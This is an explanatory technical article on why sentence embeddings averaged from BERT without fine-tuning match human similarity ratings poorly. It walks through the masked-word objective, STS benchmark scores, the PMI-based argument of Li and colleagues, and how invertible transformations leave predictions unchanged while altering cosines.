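# Why masked language model pretraining does not directly yield good sentence embeddings

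## What is a masked language model, and how is a sentence embedding taken from it?

A masked language model (MLM) is a neural network that learns by predicting words hidden from a text, using the words on both sides of each gap. The standard example is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built it as a general starting point for language tasks. The network is trained once on a very large amount of plain text, then adjusted briefly with labelled examples of a particular task, such as answering questions. This second stage is called fine-tuning, and with it BERT set records on eleven language benchmarks.

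A sentence embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that represents a whole sentence. Ideally, sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, so a computer can compare meanings by arithmetic. The main advantage is speed. BERT usually scores a pair of sentences by processing both together, so the network has to run once for every pair. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) reports that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences this way takes 49,995,000 runs, or about 65 hours on one graphics card. Embedding each sentence once and comparing the vectors takes about five seconds.

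People began taking sentence embeddings directly from BERT, without fine-tuning. The embeddings turned out to be poor, and researchers have since disagreed about why. One could reasonably expect better, since a network that predicts masked words well has to learn a good deal about what the surrounding text means.

### Tokens, layers and masking

BERT works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. Common words are single tokens, and rarer ones are split into several. The *Frequently Asked Questions* of bert-as-service, a once popular tool for turning sentences into BERT vectors, gives the example of "unaffable", which is split into "un", "aff" and "able". The software also adds two markers that are not words: a classification marker, usually written CLS, at the start of the input, and a separator at the end of each sentence.

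Each token enters the network as a vector from a learned table, plus a vector for its position and another for which of two input sentences it belongs to. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the base model. Every layer recomputes each token's vector as a weighted mixture that draws on all the other tokens, to the left and to the right, and the weights depend on the tokens themselves. After the last layer there is still one vector per token, 768 numbers long, but it now reflects the sentence around it. The token "bank" ends up with different vectors in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. (The large version of BERT has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers.)

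The training text was 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. For each stretch of text the procedure picks 15% of the token positions at random, and the network has to predict the original token at those positions only. What happens to a chosen token varies. Devlin and colleagues illustrate it with "my dog is hairy", where the draw has fallen on "hairy":

- 80% of the time a mask marker replaces the word, so the network sees "my dog is" and then a blank.
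- 10% of the time a random word replaces it, as in "my dog is apple".
- 10% of the time it stays as it was.

In a stretch of 128 tokens, the length BERT used for most of its training, about 19 positions are chosen and about 15 of those are masked. Of the chosen positions, 10% get a random token and 10% are left unchanged because the mask marker never appears when people later fine-tune the network on real tasks, and masking every chosen position would make that mismatch worse. Devlin and colleagues add that the network must keep a useful vector at every position, since it might have to predict any ordinary-looking token. This does not establish that the vectors people later average are the ones this training shaped.

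BERT had a second training task, which was to predict from the CLS vector alone whether the second stretch of text in an input followed the first in the source. It did in half of the inputs, and in the rest the second stretch was picked at random. BERT reached 97% to 98% accuracy on this task.

### How the network scores words

To predict the token at a chosen position, BERT computes a context vector, h_c, where c is the text that the network can see. (A small extra layer, the prediction head, does the last step, so h_c is not quite the vector that leaves layer twelve.) The network also stores a learned word vector, w_x, for every vocabulary item x. The score of x in this context is the dot product of the two vectors: multiply them number by number and add up the results. A function called the softmax then turns all 30,000 scores into probabilities that sum to one. In the notation of Li,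 Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*:

p(x | c) = exp(h_c · w_x) / Σ_x′ exp(h_c · w_x′)

The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary, so one token's probability can rise only if the probability of others falls. Training minimizes the loss, which is −log p(x | c) for the original token x, averaged over the chosen positions.

As a made-up example, suppose the vocabulary has three words, with scores of 5, 3 and 1. The exponentials are about 148, 20 and 2.7, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The loss is 0.14 if the first word is correct and 2.14 if the second is. Training adjusts the layers and the word vectors together to reduce the loss, and BERT's training ran for a million steps.

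### From token vectors to one sentence vector

To get a sentence embedding, one runs the sentence through the network with nothing masked and ignores the word-prediction step. What comes out is a table with a row of 768 numbers for each token. Sentences differ in length, so the tables differ in size, and something has to reduce each one to a single vector. This is pooling, and there are two common recipes. One keeps the CLS row and drops the rest. The other, mean pooling, averages the rows:

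s = (t_1 + t_2 + … + t_n) / n

where t_i is the vector of token i.

The usual way to compare two sentence vectors u and v is their cosine similarity, the dot product divided by both lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and a length of 5 each, so their cosine similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96.

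*SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) includes "Two boys on a couch are playing video games" and "Two boys are playing a video game" as an example pair for human raters. All the words are common, so we can count each as one token. With the full stop and the two markers, the first sentence has 12 tokens and the second has 10. BERT processes the sentences separately and produces a table of 12 rows for the first and 10 rows for the second. Averaging each column gives 768 numbers per sentence, and the cosine between the two lists is the model's similarity for the pair. The CLS recipe instead uses the cosine between the top rows of the two tables.

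The cosine will very likely be high, but that means little by itself. The bert-as-service page advises users puzzled that their cosines always exceed 0.8 to ignore the absolute value and look at the ranking. In an online DeepLearning.AI lesson, *token vs. sentence embedding*, mean-pooled BERT gives high cosines for nearly all of 50 test pairs, regardless of how similar people rated them. It is more useful to check whether the two boys get a higher cosine than an unrelated pair, such as Cer and colleagues' example of a black dog running through the snow and a race car driver driving through the mud.

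### Measuring agreement with people

Semantic textual similarity (STS) tests use comparisons like these. People rate sentence pairs from 0, for no overlap in meaning, to 5, for the same meaning. The pair about the boys and their video game is a model example of a 4, because the sentences differ only in an unimportant detail, the couch. The pair about the dog and the driver is a 0. "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" get a 2, because they share most of their words but describe opposite events. Raters judge similarity, not relatedness, so "night" and "day" should not score high even though they are closely related.

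Research teams competed on new STS data every year from 2012 to 2017. Five crowd workers rated each English pair in the 2017 data, and the average of their ratings became the reference score. Cer and colleagues then selected 8,628 English pairs from all the years as a lasting standard called the STS benchmark. Its test portion has 1,379 pairs from captions, news and forums.

Agreement between the model's cosines and the human ratings is usually given as a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. Sort the pairs by human rating, sort them again by cosine, and let d be the difference between a pair's two ranks. With n pairs and no ties,

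ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose people rate four sentence pairs 5, 4, 1 and 0, and the model's cosines for them are 0.95, 0.91, 0.93 and 0.84. The cosines put the middle two pairs in the opposite order from the ratings, so Σd² is 2 and Spearman's ρ is 0.8. Papers usually multiply ρ by 100 and would report this as 80. All four cosines are above 0.8, but this doesn't affect ρ, which depends only on their order.

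The yearly competitions instead used Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores fall on a straight line. *Task-Oriented Intrinsic Evaluation of Semantic Textual Similarity* (Reimers, Beyer and Gurevych) found that Pearson correlation could mislead people choosing a system for a practical task, and later work on sentence embeddings mostly follows the paper in preferring Spearman correlation.

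### The 2019 scores

In 2019, Reimers and Gurevych knew of no earlier work that had checked whether the common methods of representing a sentence with BERT produced useful embeddings. They tested BERT without fine-tuning on the STS benchmark, where mean pooling over the last layer scored 46.35 and the CLS vector scored 16.50.

Their baseline was GloVe, a 2014 table of word vectors that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. Averaging the GloVe vectors of a sentence's words also discards word order. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2024) point out in *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* that "dog chased human" and "human chased dog" get identical embeddings. The GloVe average still scored 58.02, almost twelve points higher than BERT, which uses context and word order and has 110 million parameters.

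BERT's score with averaged vectors is harder to explain than its score with the CLS vector. Devlin and colleagues had warned in a footnote that the CLS vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning, because it was trained on the next-sentence task.

Sentence embeddings can score well above zero on these tests through word overlap alone. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius gave every token a fixed random vector, which carries no meaning, and averaged the vectors in each sentence. This scored 50.3 over eight STS tasks, against 61.3 for a plain average of BERT's own vectors. Sentences that share words get similar averages whatever the vectors are, and they often mean similar things. A score in the forties or fifties is therefore weaker evidence of captured meaning than it looks.

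The size of the gap in the 2019 result depends heavily on how the embedding is taken from the model. Li and colleagues repeated the last-layer average and got 47.29 on the benchmark, close to the original figure. When they averaged the last two layers, they got 59.04, about a point above GloVe. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021) got similar scores in *WhiteningBERT*, with 58.15 from the first layer alone and 59.05 from the first and last layers together. Scores on the other test sets also depend on the method. All the scores below are for the base model without fine-tuning; the first three columns of scores are from Reimers and Gurevych and the last is from Li and colleagues.

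| Test set | Averaged GloVe | BERT, CLS vector | BERT, mean of last layer | BERT, mean of last two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS 2012 | 55.14 | 20.16 | 38.78 | 57.84 |
| STS 2013 | 70.66 | 30.01 | 57.98 | 61.95 |
| STS 2014 | 59.73 | 20.09 | 57.98 | 62.48 |
| STS 2015 | 68.25 | 36.88 | 63.15 | 70.95 |
| STS 2016 | 63.66 | 38.08 | 61.06 | 69.81 |
| STS benchmark | 58.02 | 16.50 | 46.35 | 59.04 |
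| SICK-R (relatedness) | 53.76 | 42.63 | 58.40 | 63.75 |

BERT scores below GloVe on six of the seven sets when the embedding uses only the last layer. With the last two layers, it scores above GloVe on six of the seven, but its average lead across all seven is only two or three points. So the common claim that BERT embeddings are worse than GloVe holds when only the last layer is used. It is still somewhat odd that, even when the last two layers are used, a deep network that reads whole sentences in context barely improves on a lookup table of word vectors.

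However, BERT does very well on the same test after some training for it. Fine-tuned on the benchmark's 5,749 labelled training pairs, and reading both sentences of a pair together, it scored 84.30 in Reimers and Gurevych's runs. Devlin and colleagues had reported 85.8, and 86.5 for the large model. Reimers and Gurevych's own model, Sentence-BERT, matched their BERT result while embedding each sentence separately. It used the same mean pooling and cosine similarity as the failed recipe, and scored 84.67 after training on the labelled pairs.

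Averaging token vectors and comparing the averages by cosine can work, then. The problem is with the vectors as masked-word training leaves them, which researchers often call untrained sentence embeddings even though the network has been trained on billions of words. The further training they need can be short. Sentence-BERT reached 77.03 with no STS labels after a single pass over sentence pairs labelled for whether one follows from or contradicts the other, and Reimers and Gurevych report that this tuning took under 20 minutes.

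## Why would predicting masked words be expected to capture meaning?

Li and colleagues argued in 2020 that masked-word training should place BERT's embeddings of texts with similar meanings close together, even though the training task doesn't involve judging similarity. When the embeddings scored poorly anyway, they concluded that the vectors do hold the meaning, but in a form that cosine similarity uses badly. If their argument is right, a fairly simple transformation might be enough to fix the vectors, but otherwise training may never have arranged them by meaning.

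The argument starts with algebra about one context and one word. It ends with a much looser claim about pairs of contexts.

### What a word's score measures

BERT's masked-word training maximizes this sum:

Σ_t m_t log p(x_t | x̂)

Here x̂ is the text with some words hidden, x_t is the original word at position t, m_t is 1 where the network has to make a prediction and 0 elsewhere, and log is the natural logarithm. Li and colleagues print the formula without the logarithm, which must be a mistake. If two hidden words each get a probability of 0.5, the probability of both together is 0.25, and adding the logarithms gives log 0.25, or −1.39. Adding the raw probabilities gives 1, which is not the probability of anything here. The mistake doesn't affect the rest of the argument, which doesn't use the formula.

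*XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) treats the sum of log probabilities as only an approximation of the hidden words' joint log probability, because BERT predicts each hidden word separately. Suppose both words of the city are missing from "The flight to ___ ___ was late". BERT might split its probability evenly between "New" and "Los" for the first gap and between "York" and "Angeles" for the second. "New Angeles" would then be as likely as "New York". This weakness of the objective matters little for an argument about one hidden word at a time.

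Now take a single hidden word x in a context c, and write Z_c for the denominator in the softmax formula for p(x | c). Taking logarithms of that formula and rearranging gives

h_c · w_x = log p(x | c) + log Z_c

This holds for any softmax model, even an untrained one, as long as p is the model's own probability. The last term, which Li and colleagues call λ_c, depends only on the context.

Training enters at the next step. A well-trained model gives each word roughly the probability with which it really fills the gap in the language. We can then let p stand for the true probabilities and replace the equals sign:

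h_c · w_x ≈ log p(x | c) + λ_c

Li and colleagues take this step from *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017), which proves that a softmax model matches the true probabilities if and only if its scores equal the true log probabilities plus some constant for each context. The constant can be any number because adding, say, 10 to every score in a context multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which cancels when the softmax divides by their sum.

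The same paper explains why the equality should stay approximate even after perfect training. Consider a table of true log probabilities with a row for each context and a column for each word. Its rank is, roughly, the number of independent patterns needed to build all the rows. If the rank exceeds the length of the vectors by more than one, no softmax model with vectors of that length can get every context right. BERT has 768 numbers per vector and about 30,000 vocabulary entries, so the rank could far exceed this limit. That natural language has such a high rank is a plausible conjecture. Replacing the single softmax with a mixture of several, which avoids the limit, lowered the test perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of a recurrent network on a standard news corpus from 58.8 to 55.97 with slightly fewer parameters.

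The last step rewrites the log probability. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(x, c) = log [ p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c)) ] = log [ p(x | c) / p(x) ]

A PMI of 0 means that the context makes the word neither more nor less likely than usual. Since log p(x | c) is just PMI(x, c) + log p(x), we get the formula that Li and colleagues build on:

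h_c · w_x ≈ PMI(x, c) + log p(x) + λ_c

A word's score in a context has one part for how well the word fits the context, one for how common the word is, and one that depends only on the context.

### Coffee and tea

In a made-up example, "coffee" is twice as common as "tea" in the language and slightly more likely to fill the gap in "She drank a cup of ___".

| | coffee | tea |
|---|---|---|
| Overall probability, p(x) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
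| Probability in this gap | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| PMI with the context | 3.22 | 3.69 |
| log p(x) | −3.91 | −4.61 |
| PMI + log p(x) | −0.69 | −0.92 |

The context makes "coffee" 25 times as likely as usual and "tea" 40 times as likely, so the PMI is higher for "tea" by 0.47. But the frequency term adds 0.69 in favour of "coffee", so the score favours "coffee" by 0.22. The unknown λ_c is the same for both words and cancels. The network must therefore score "coffee" higher to predict well, even though "tea" has the stronger association with the context.

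Li and colleagues suspect that this frequency term also influences the context vectors. Their formula alone doesn't establish that, because log p(x) cancels when we compare one word's scores in two contexts. *What is the problem with BERT embeddings and how to fix them?*, a blog post about their paper, also mentions the frequency term but maintains that the PMI term is still highly associated with semantic similarity.

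### The parallel with word2vec

PMI had a good reputation as a stand-in for meaning because of earlier work on word vectors. word2vec is a popular tool from 2013 that learns one vector for each word and one for each neighbouring word. It trains them to tell real pairs of neighbours from k randomly made pairs. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what the products of these vectors converge to. They set the derivative of the loss to zero, assumed that the vectors are long enough for every product to take its best value, and got

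w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

There is no separate frequency term because word2vec draws its random neighbours in proportion to their frequency, which cancels it. For noise-contrastive estimation, a related training method, the same analysis gives log p(w | c) − log k, which is closer to BERT's case.

In Levy and Goldberg's account, PMI fills a table with words as rows and contexts as columns. Each cell measures how strongly a word is associated with a context. Measuring the similarity of two words requires comparing two rows, and for BERT sentences we would need to compare two columns. Li and colleagues describe PMI as a common mathematical surrogate for similarity between words, and conclude that the product of a context vector and a word vector is semantically meaningful. That is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that two columns will be close whenever their contexts mean the same thing.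 Levy and Goldberg found it intuitive that words in similar contexts would get similar vectors, but knew of no formal proof that word2vec gives similar words a high dot product.

Comparing rows worked quite well in practice. Levy and Goldberg used the rows of a PMI table directly as word vectors, after subtracting log k from each cell and setting negative cells to zero. On WordSim-353, a set of word pairs with human ratings, the best version of these vectors reached a correlation of 0.687 with the ratings, against 0.666 for the best word2vec vectors. On MEN, another such set, the correlations were 0.721 and 0.716.

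### Words as hubs

To get from words to sentences, Li and colleagues need to compare two contexts. The training loss multiplies context vectors by word vectors but never by each other, so they concede that they can hardly derive what h_c · h_c′ represents and instead argue indirectly, through the words.

Suppose "coffee" is the missing word in both "She drank a cup of ___" and "The café sells fresh ___". Training lowers the loss by raising the score of "coffee" in both contexts, which pulls both context vectors towards the vector for "coffee". The softmax also pushes them away from the vectors of other words. The two context vectors should therefore end up closer to each other, even though training never compares them. The same applies to every word in the vocabulary.

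We can compute the pull. The direction that reduces the loss fastest for a context vector is

w_x − Σ_x′ p(x′ | c) w_x′

which is the vector of the correct word minus the average of all word vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. For a toy case, let the vocabulary be "coffee" at (1, 0) and "rain" at (−1, 0), and let two contexts start at (0, 1) and (0, −1), pointing in opposite directions. Both words score 0 in both contexts, so each gets a probability of 0.5 and the average word vector is (0, 0). If "coffee" is the right answer both times, a step of size 1 adds (1, 0) to each context vector. They are now (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine has gone from −1 to 0. After a second step it is about 0.21. The steps shrink as the predictions get better, and the second number in each vector never changes because it has no effect on the scores.

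Li and colleagues add that the effect can spread. If context A shares a word with context B, and B shares another word with context C, then a change to A can move B and, through it, C. They present these higher-order links as another way for the vectors to pick up meaning, and sometimes they probably are. But a chain can also link unrelated contexts. "She drank a cup of ___" shares "coffee" with "There was ___ on his shirt", which shares "blood" with "The police found traces of ___". It isn't obvious that moving the first and last of these closer together improves the vectors.

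The toy calculation also assumes that context vectors can move freely. BERT computes all its context vectors with the same network weights, so a training step on one text also shifts the vectors of other texts. BERT's contexts also almost never repeat. A neighbouring word such as "cup" occurs thousands of times in a corpus with many different partners, and word2vec can learn from all of them, whereas a whole passage with a gap in it usually occurs once, with one word in the gap. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, points out that word sequences have no built-in geometry, so what a model observes in one sequence does not directly inform it about another. Whether two contexts that "coffee" completes end up close therefore depends on how the network generalizes, which the hub argument does not cover.

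The formula for the scores can be derived if the model is good enough, but the hub effect and its spread through chains are only plausible. Li and colleagues describe both with "could" and "should", and offer no proof or direct measurement.

### Later proofs

More recent theory supports a version of the hub effect, under strong assumptions. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) analyzes models that predict the next word from the words before it. It assumes that each context vector can take any value and that vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words. As a penalty on large vectors shrinks to zero, the trained solution changes so that contexts that can be followed by the same set of next words converge to the same direction, and the cosine between their vectors approaches 1.

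In a small transformer with a vocabulary of 104 words and 128-dimensional vectors, the context vectors matched the prediction well after training on simplified children's stories had brought the loss almost as low as it could go. With a 12-layer model and 100 stories, the vectors for contexts with the same possible next words again aligned, and those for contexts with no next words in common had low correlation. BERT is far from these conditions. Its vocabulary is about forty times larger than its vector dimension, it predicts from context on both sides, and its training stops well before the loss reaches its minimum.

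The result also gives a reason to doubt that cosine similarity tracks meaning. The shared direction depends only on which words are possible, not on their frequencies. For example, "The ambulance came at once and he is now ___" and "The ambulance came too late and he is now ___" can both end in "alive" or "dead", with the odds reversed. If the possible endings are the same, Zhao and colleagues' theorem implies that the two vectors converge to one direction. A smaller component of each vector still keeps the odds right, so the model predicts correctly in both cases, but the shared component keeps growing and dominates the cosine.

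Wang's theorem does cover masked prediction, and it needs no assumption about the length of the vectors. It concerns word vectors. Wang measures how differently two words are distributed over contexts with the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If a softmax model predicts accurately, the distance between two word vectors determines this number within upper and lower bounds, up to an error of

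√(ε / p)

where ε is the model's average prediction error and p is the frequency of the rarer word. The error is large for most words. With "tea" as the rarer word, p is 0.01. A prediction error of 0.01 then makes the whole term equal to 1, as large as the distance itself can be, and the theorem no longer restricts anything. To bring the term down to 0.1, the prediction error would have to be 0.0001. An average entry in a vocabulary of 30,000 has a frequency of about 0.00003, and there the error would have to be around 0.0000003. Wang acknowledges that the result is reliable only when both words are moderately frequent.

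Wang proves no such theorem for contexts. Given the word vectors, a context vector identifies a distribution over words, but the training objective leaves considerable freedom in choosing the context and word vectors together.

### Contexts that share a prediction without sharing a meaning

Even if training does pull together contexts that predict the same words, the argument still needs those contexts to have similar meanings. *InfoLM* (2021), a method for scoring machine-written text, relies on a related idea. A model that reads "The ___ was delicious" might give high probability to "food" and "meal", and two similar sentences should have several gaps with matching predictions. The paper offers this as an intuition and explicitly makes no claim about how matching predictions relate to the similarity of the contexts.

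Antonyms are the standard problem. "I like this ___" and "I dislike this ___" both go well with "restaurant", "song" and "idea", so these shared words pull the vectors for the two contexts together. Contexts such as "I ___ this restaurant" also pull together the vectors for "like" and "dislike", since both words fit. Under Wang's conditions, perfect prediction requires words with identical distributions over contexts to have identical vectors.

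Li and colleagues use the restaurant sentences as an example of where BERT embeddings may fail. They also counted the edits needed to turn one sentence of a pair into the other, and correlated this edit distance with similarity on the validation set of the STS benchmark. The correlation was −24.61 for human ratings and −50.49 for BERT, so BERT's similarities follow surface wording much more closely than people's do. The hub effect need not be the cause, though, since the experiment with random token vectors showed that shared tokens are enough to make averages similar.

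Unrelated contexts can also share a prediction. "She was born ___ 1848" and "Leave the cake ___ the oven" both call for "in". PMI discounts such common words, but not enough. If "in" makes up 2% of all words and has a 95% chance of filling each gap, its PMI with each context is log 47.5, or 3.86, which is higher than the PMI of "coffee" with the cup.

Sentences with the same meaning can have gaps that take different words. "He died last ___" and "He passed away in ___" report the same event, but the first gap takes "week" or "night" and the second takes "hospital" or "London". The likely words can also differ between gaps in a single sentence. If we hide "couch" in "Two boys on a couch are playing video games", the likely answers are pieces of furniture, but if we hide "games", only one answer is likely. The hub argument doesn't imply that these two context vectors are close, although they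 come from the same sentence.

The second of those gaps is also easy to fill without understanding the sentence, since the word "video" nearly determines the answer. Levine, Lenz and colleagues (2020) argue in *PMI-Masking* that hiding words uniformly at random lets a model reduce its loss by using shallow local signals like this. They used PMI to find word sequences that tend to occur together, and hid each sequence as a unit. Models trained this way matched earlier masking methods in half the training time. Levine and colleagues were interested in later fine-tuning rather than sentence embeddings, but their result suggests that BERT gets part of its accuracy in ways that have little to do with what a sentence means.

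### Relatedness and sameness of meaning

Researchers working on word vectors met a similar difficulty before BERT. *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) distinguishes similarity from association, or relatedness. A cup is similar to a mug, whereas coffee and a cup are related because they often appear together, though they are very different things.

Words that people associate with each other are often similar in meaning. In a large set of such word pairs, Hill and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between the strength of the association and a similarity score from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of how concepts relate. But over 10% of the pairs, including "refrigerator" and "food", had a similarity below 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

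They then built a test of 999 word pairs that includes many such cases. Five hundred native English speakers rated the pairs, with instructions that explained the difference between similarity and association. All the models they tried, including word2vec, captured association better than similarity, and had the most trouble with pairs that are strongly associated but not similar.

The raters for WordSim-353 had instructions to count antonyms as similar, and they gave "coffee" and "cup" 6.8 out of 10, more than "car" and "train". The raters for MEN judged relatedness directly. Levy and Goldberg's correlations of about 0.7 on these older tests are therefore good evidence that PMI tracks relatedness, but much weaker evidence that it tracks sameness of meaning, which STS raters judge.

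Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that masked prediction is stricter than counting neighbours. "Coffee" and "cup" often appear near each other, but they rarely fit the same gap. For example, "She drank a ___ of tea" takes "cup" or "mug" but not "coffee". Hill and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since models trained on grammatically analysed text did better on similarity than models trained on plain text, though they found no evidence that looking at fewer neighbouring words helps. BERT gets no grammatical analysis, but it does use word order and the whole sentence on both sides of the gap. This probably removes much of the confusion between "coffee" and "cup". It helps less with "like" and "dislike", which have the same grammar and fit many of the same gaps.

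A masked language model uses the context to predict a probability for each of 30,000 words, and sentences with opposite meanings will produce different probabilities for some of them. In "I ___ this restaurant because the food is awful", "dislike" is far more likely than "like", and a model that misses this has a higher loss. *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling* (2021) proves that the masked-word loss limits how far the model can be wrong about the statistical dependence between two words, given the rest of the text. An accurate model therefore has to get the link between "awful" and "dislike" about right.

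Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, go further and model text as the product of hidden concepts. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes the concept of royalty but leaves gender open, so the next word may be "king" or "queen". They show that, for such text, learning to predict the next word with softmax and gradient descent favours giving each concept a consistent direction among the vectors. They confirmed some of their theory's predictions on LLaMA-2, a large next-word model. Their proof assumes that each word corresponds to exactly one combination of concepts. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that a small model's contexts about plants and animals formed separate clusters, although nobody had labelled them.

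These results are strong evidence that prediction teaches a network something about meaning. But separating plants from animals is a coarse distinction, and an STS test requires a model to judge whether two sentences about the same animal describe the same event. Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, tested a finer distinction of this kind. They generated 672 sentences of the form "The cat quickly chases the dog", averaged the token vectors of the large BERT model, and measured what makes two sentence vectors similar. Compared with sharing neither subject nor object, sharing both raised the cosine by 1.60 standard deviations, and having the two swapped, so that the dog chases the cat, raised it by 1.39.

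However, the two models with further training for sentence embeddings barely responded to the swap either (2.98 against 2.85 for one of them). Models of that kind do well on STS, so insensitivity to who did what to whom cannot be why BERT does badly. Much the same applies to antonyms and relatedness. GloVe learns from counts of which words occur near each other, a cruder form of the same premise BERT relies on, yet plain averages of its vectors still beat BERT's last layer. The weak link between shared contexts and shared meaning may well limit how good any such embedding can get, but it doesn't explain why BERT's came out worse than GloVe's. The problem more likely lies in the step from good predictions to a useful cosine.

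## Does the training objective fix the similarity between two contexts?

Masked-word training does not fix the cosine between two context vectors. Two models can make exactly the same predictions even if the cosine for the same pair of contexts is 0.97 in one and −0.6 in the other. Li and colleagues concede that pretraining never computes h_c · h_c′, the dot product of two context vectors, and this is therefore a more serious problem than they suggest.

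### Changing the vectors without changing a prediction

A context vector enters the loss only through its scores, the dot products h_c · w_x. Take any invertible matrix A, which is a linear transformation that another matrix can undo. Replace every context vector h by Ah, and every word vector w by A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A with its rows and columns swapped. Then

(Ah) · (A⁻ᵀw) = hᵀ Aᵀ A⁻ᵀ w = h · w

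If we multiply every context vector by an invertible matrix and every word vector by the inverse of that matrix's transpose, the scores, probabilities and loss stay the same, but the dot product between two contexts can change. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that we can also add one fixed vector to all the word vectors. This adds the same number to every score in a context, and the softmax cancels it. They conclude that there is no obvious reason to expect calculations with the ordinary dot product to be meaningful.

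Suppose a model has vectors of two numbers and a vocabulary of four words: "coffee" at (1, 0), "petrol" at (−1, 0), "milk" at (0, 1) and "wine" at (0, −1). The context "With breakfast she drank ___" has the vector (2, 1), and "After dinner she drank ___" has (2, −1). "Coffee" is the most likely word in both contexts, and the second most likely is "milk" at breakfast and "wine" after dinner. The table shows this model beside two transformed versions. One halves the first number of each context vector and doubles the second, and the other does the reverse.

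| | Original | A = diag(½, 2) | A = diag(2, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast context | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (4, 0.5) |
| Dinner context | (2, −1) | (1, −2) | (4, −0.5) |
| "coffee" | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| "milk" | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 2) |
| Score of "milk" at breakfast | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probabilities at breakfast (coffee, milk, wine, petrol) | 0.70, 0.26, 0.03, 0.01 | the same | the same |
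| Cosine of the two contexts | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.97 |

More generally, we can choose A to give any two context vectors any cosine strictly between −1 and 1, as long as the vectors don't lie on the same line through the origin.

STS tests use only the order of the cosines, but the order can change too. Suppose we add the context "The farmer filled the tank with ___" at (−2, 1), where petrol is the most likely word and milk the second most likely. In the original model, the breakfast context is closer to the dinner context (0.6) than to the tank context (−0.6). With A = diag(½, 2), the two cosines swap, so the breakfast context is closer to the tank context.

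Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, took a small network trained to recognize images of handwritten digits, multiplied its hidden vectors by an invertible matrix, and put the inverse into the weights of the next layer. The network classified every test image the same way as before, and its scores changed by at most 0.000015, which is rounding error. But the cosine similarity between two images' hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average.

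Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours by cosine before and after the change, and reports that roughly 28% of neighbours changed. That figure is one minus the overlap between the two lists, 0.72. The overlap is the number of neighbours on both lists divided by the number on either, so about 8.4 of the ten neighbours stayed and about 16% dropped out. A network for small colour photographs gave a similar overlap, although its cosines moved by only 0.05 on average. Because Cain chose the matrices, the experiment shows how far cosines can move without changing the predictions, but not how far they differ between networks produced by ordinary training.

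### What equal predictions guarantee

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) considers two models of the softmax form that have vectors of the same length and give every word the same probability in every context. It proves that usually one invertible matrix turns all the context vectors of one model into those of the other, and another matrix does the same for the word vectors. Roeder and colleagues count BERT among the models that the theorem covers.

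The proof is short. In any context, divide the probability of a word a by the probability of a word b. The softmax denominators cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is

(w_a − w_b) · h_c

Both models must agree on this number. Now collect 768 such pairs of words, as many as a BERT vector has entries, and write the differences w_a − w_b as the columns of a matrix, L for one model and L′ for the other. Agreement on all the pairs means Lᵀh = L′ᵀh′, and therefore

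h′ = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ h

with the same matrix for every context.

This step requires L and L′ to be invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. The condition needs at least 769 words whose vectors don't all lie in a smaller subspace. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so it should easily meet this condition.

Roeder and colleagues also trained a small word-prediction model with two-dimensional vectors twice on the same text. The two sets of context vectors look different when plotted, but a linear transformation fitted from one to the other makes them nearly coincide. So separate training runs end up with different versions of roughly the same model.

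*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) works out what happens without the diversity condition. Any part of a context vector at right angles to all the differences between word vectors has no effect on the predictions. For example, the toy vectors could have a third number that is 0 for all four words. If it is 10 for both the breakfast and the dinner context, their cosine is 0.98. If it is 10 for one and −10 for the other, the cosine is −0.92, with the same predictions. BERT's word vectors probably leave no direction completely unused, but they may vary very little in some directions. A context vector could have large numbers in those directions that have almost no effect on the predictions but count fully toward the cosine.

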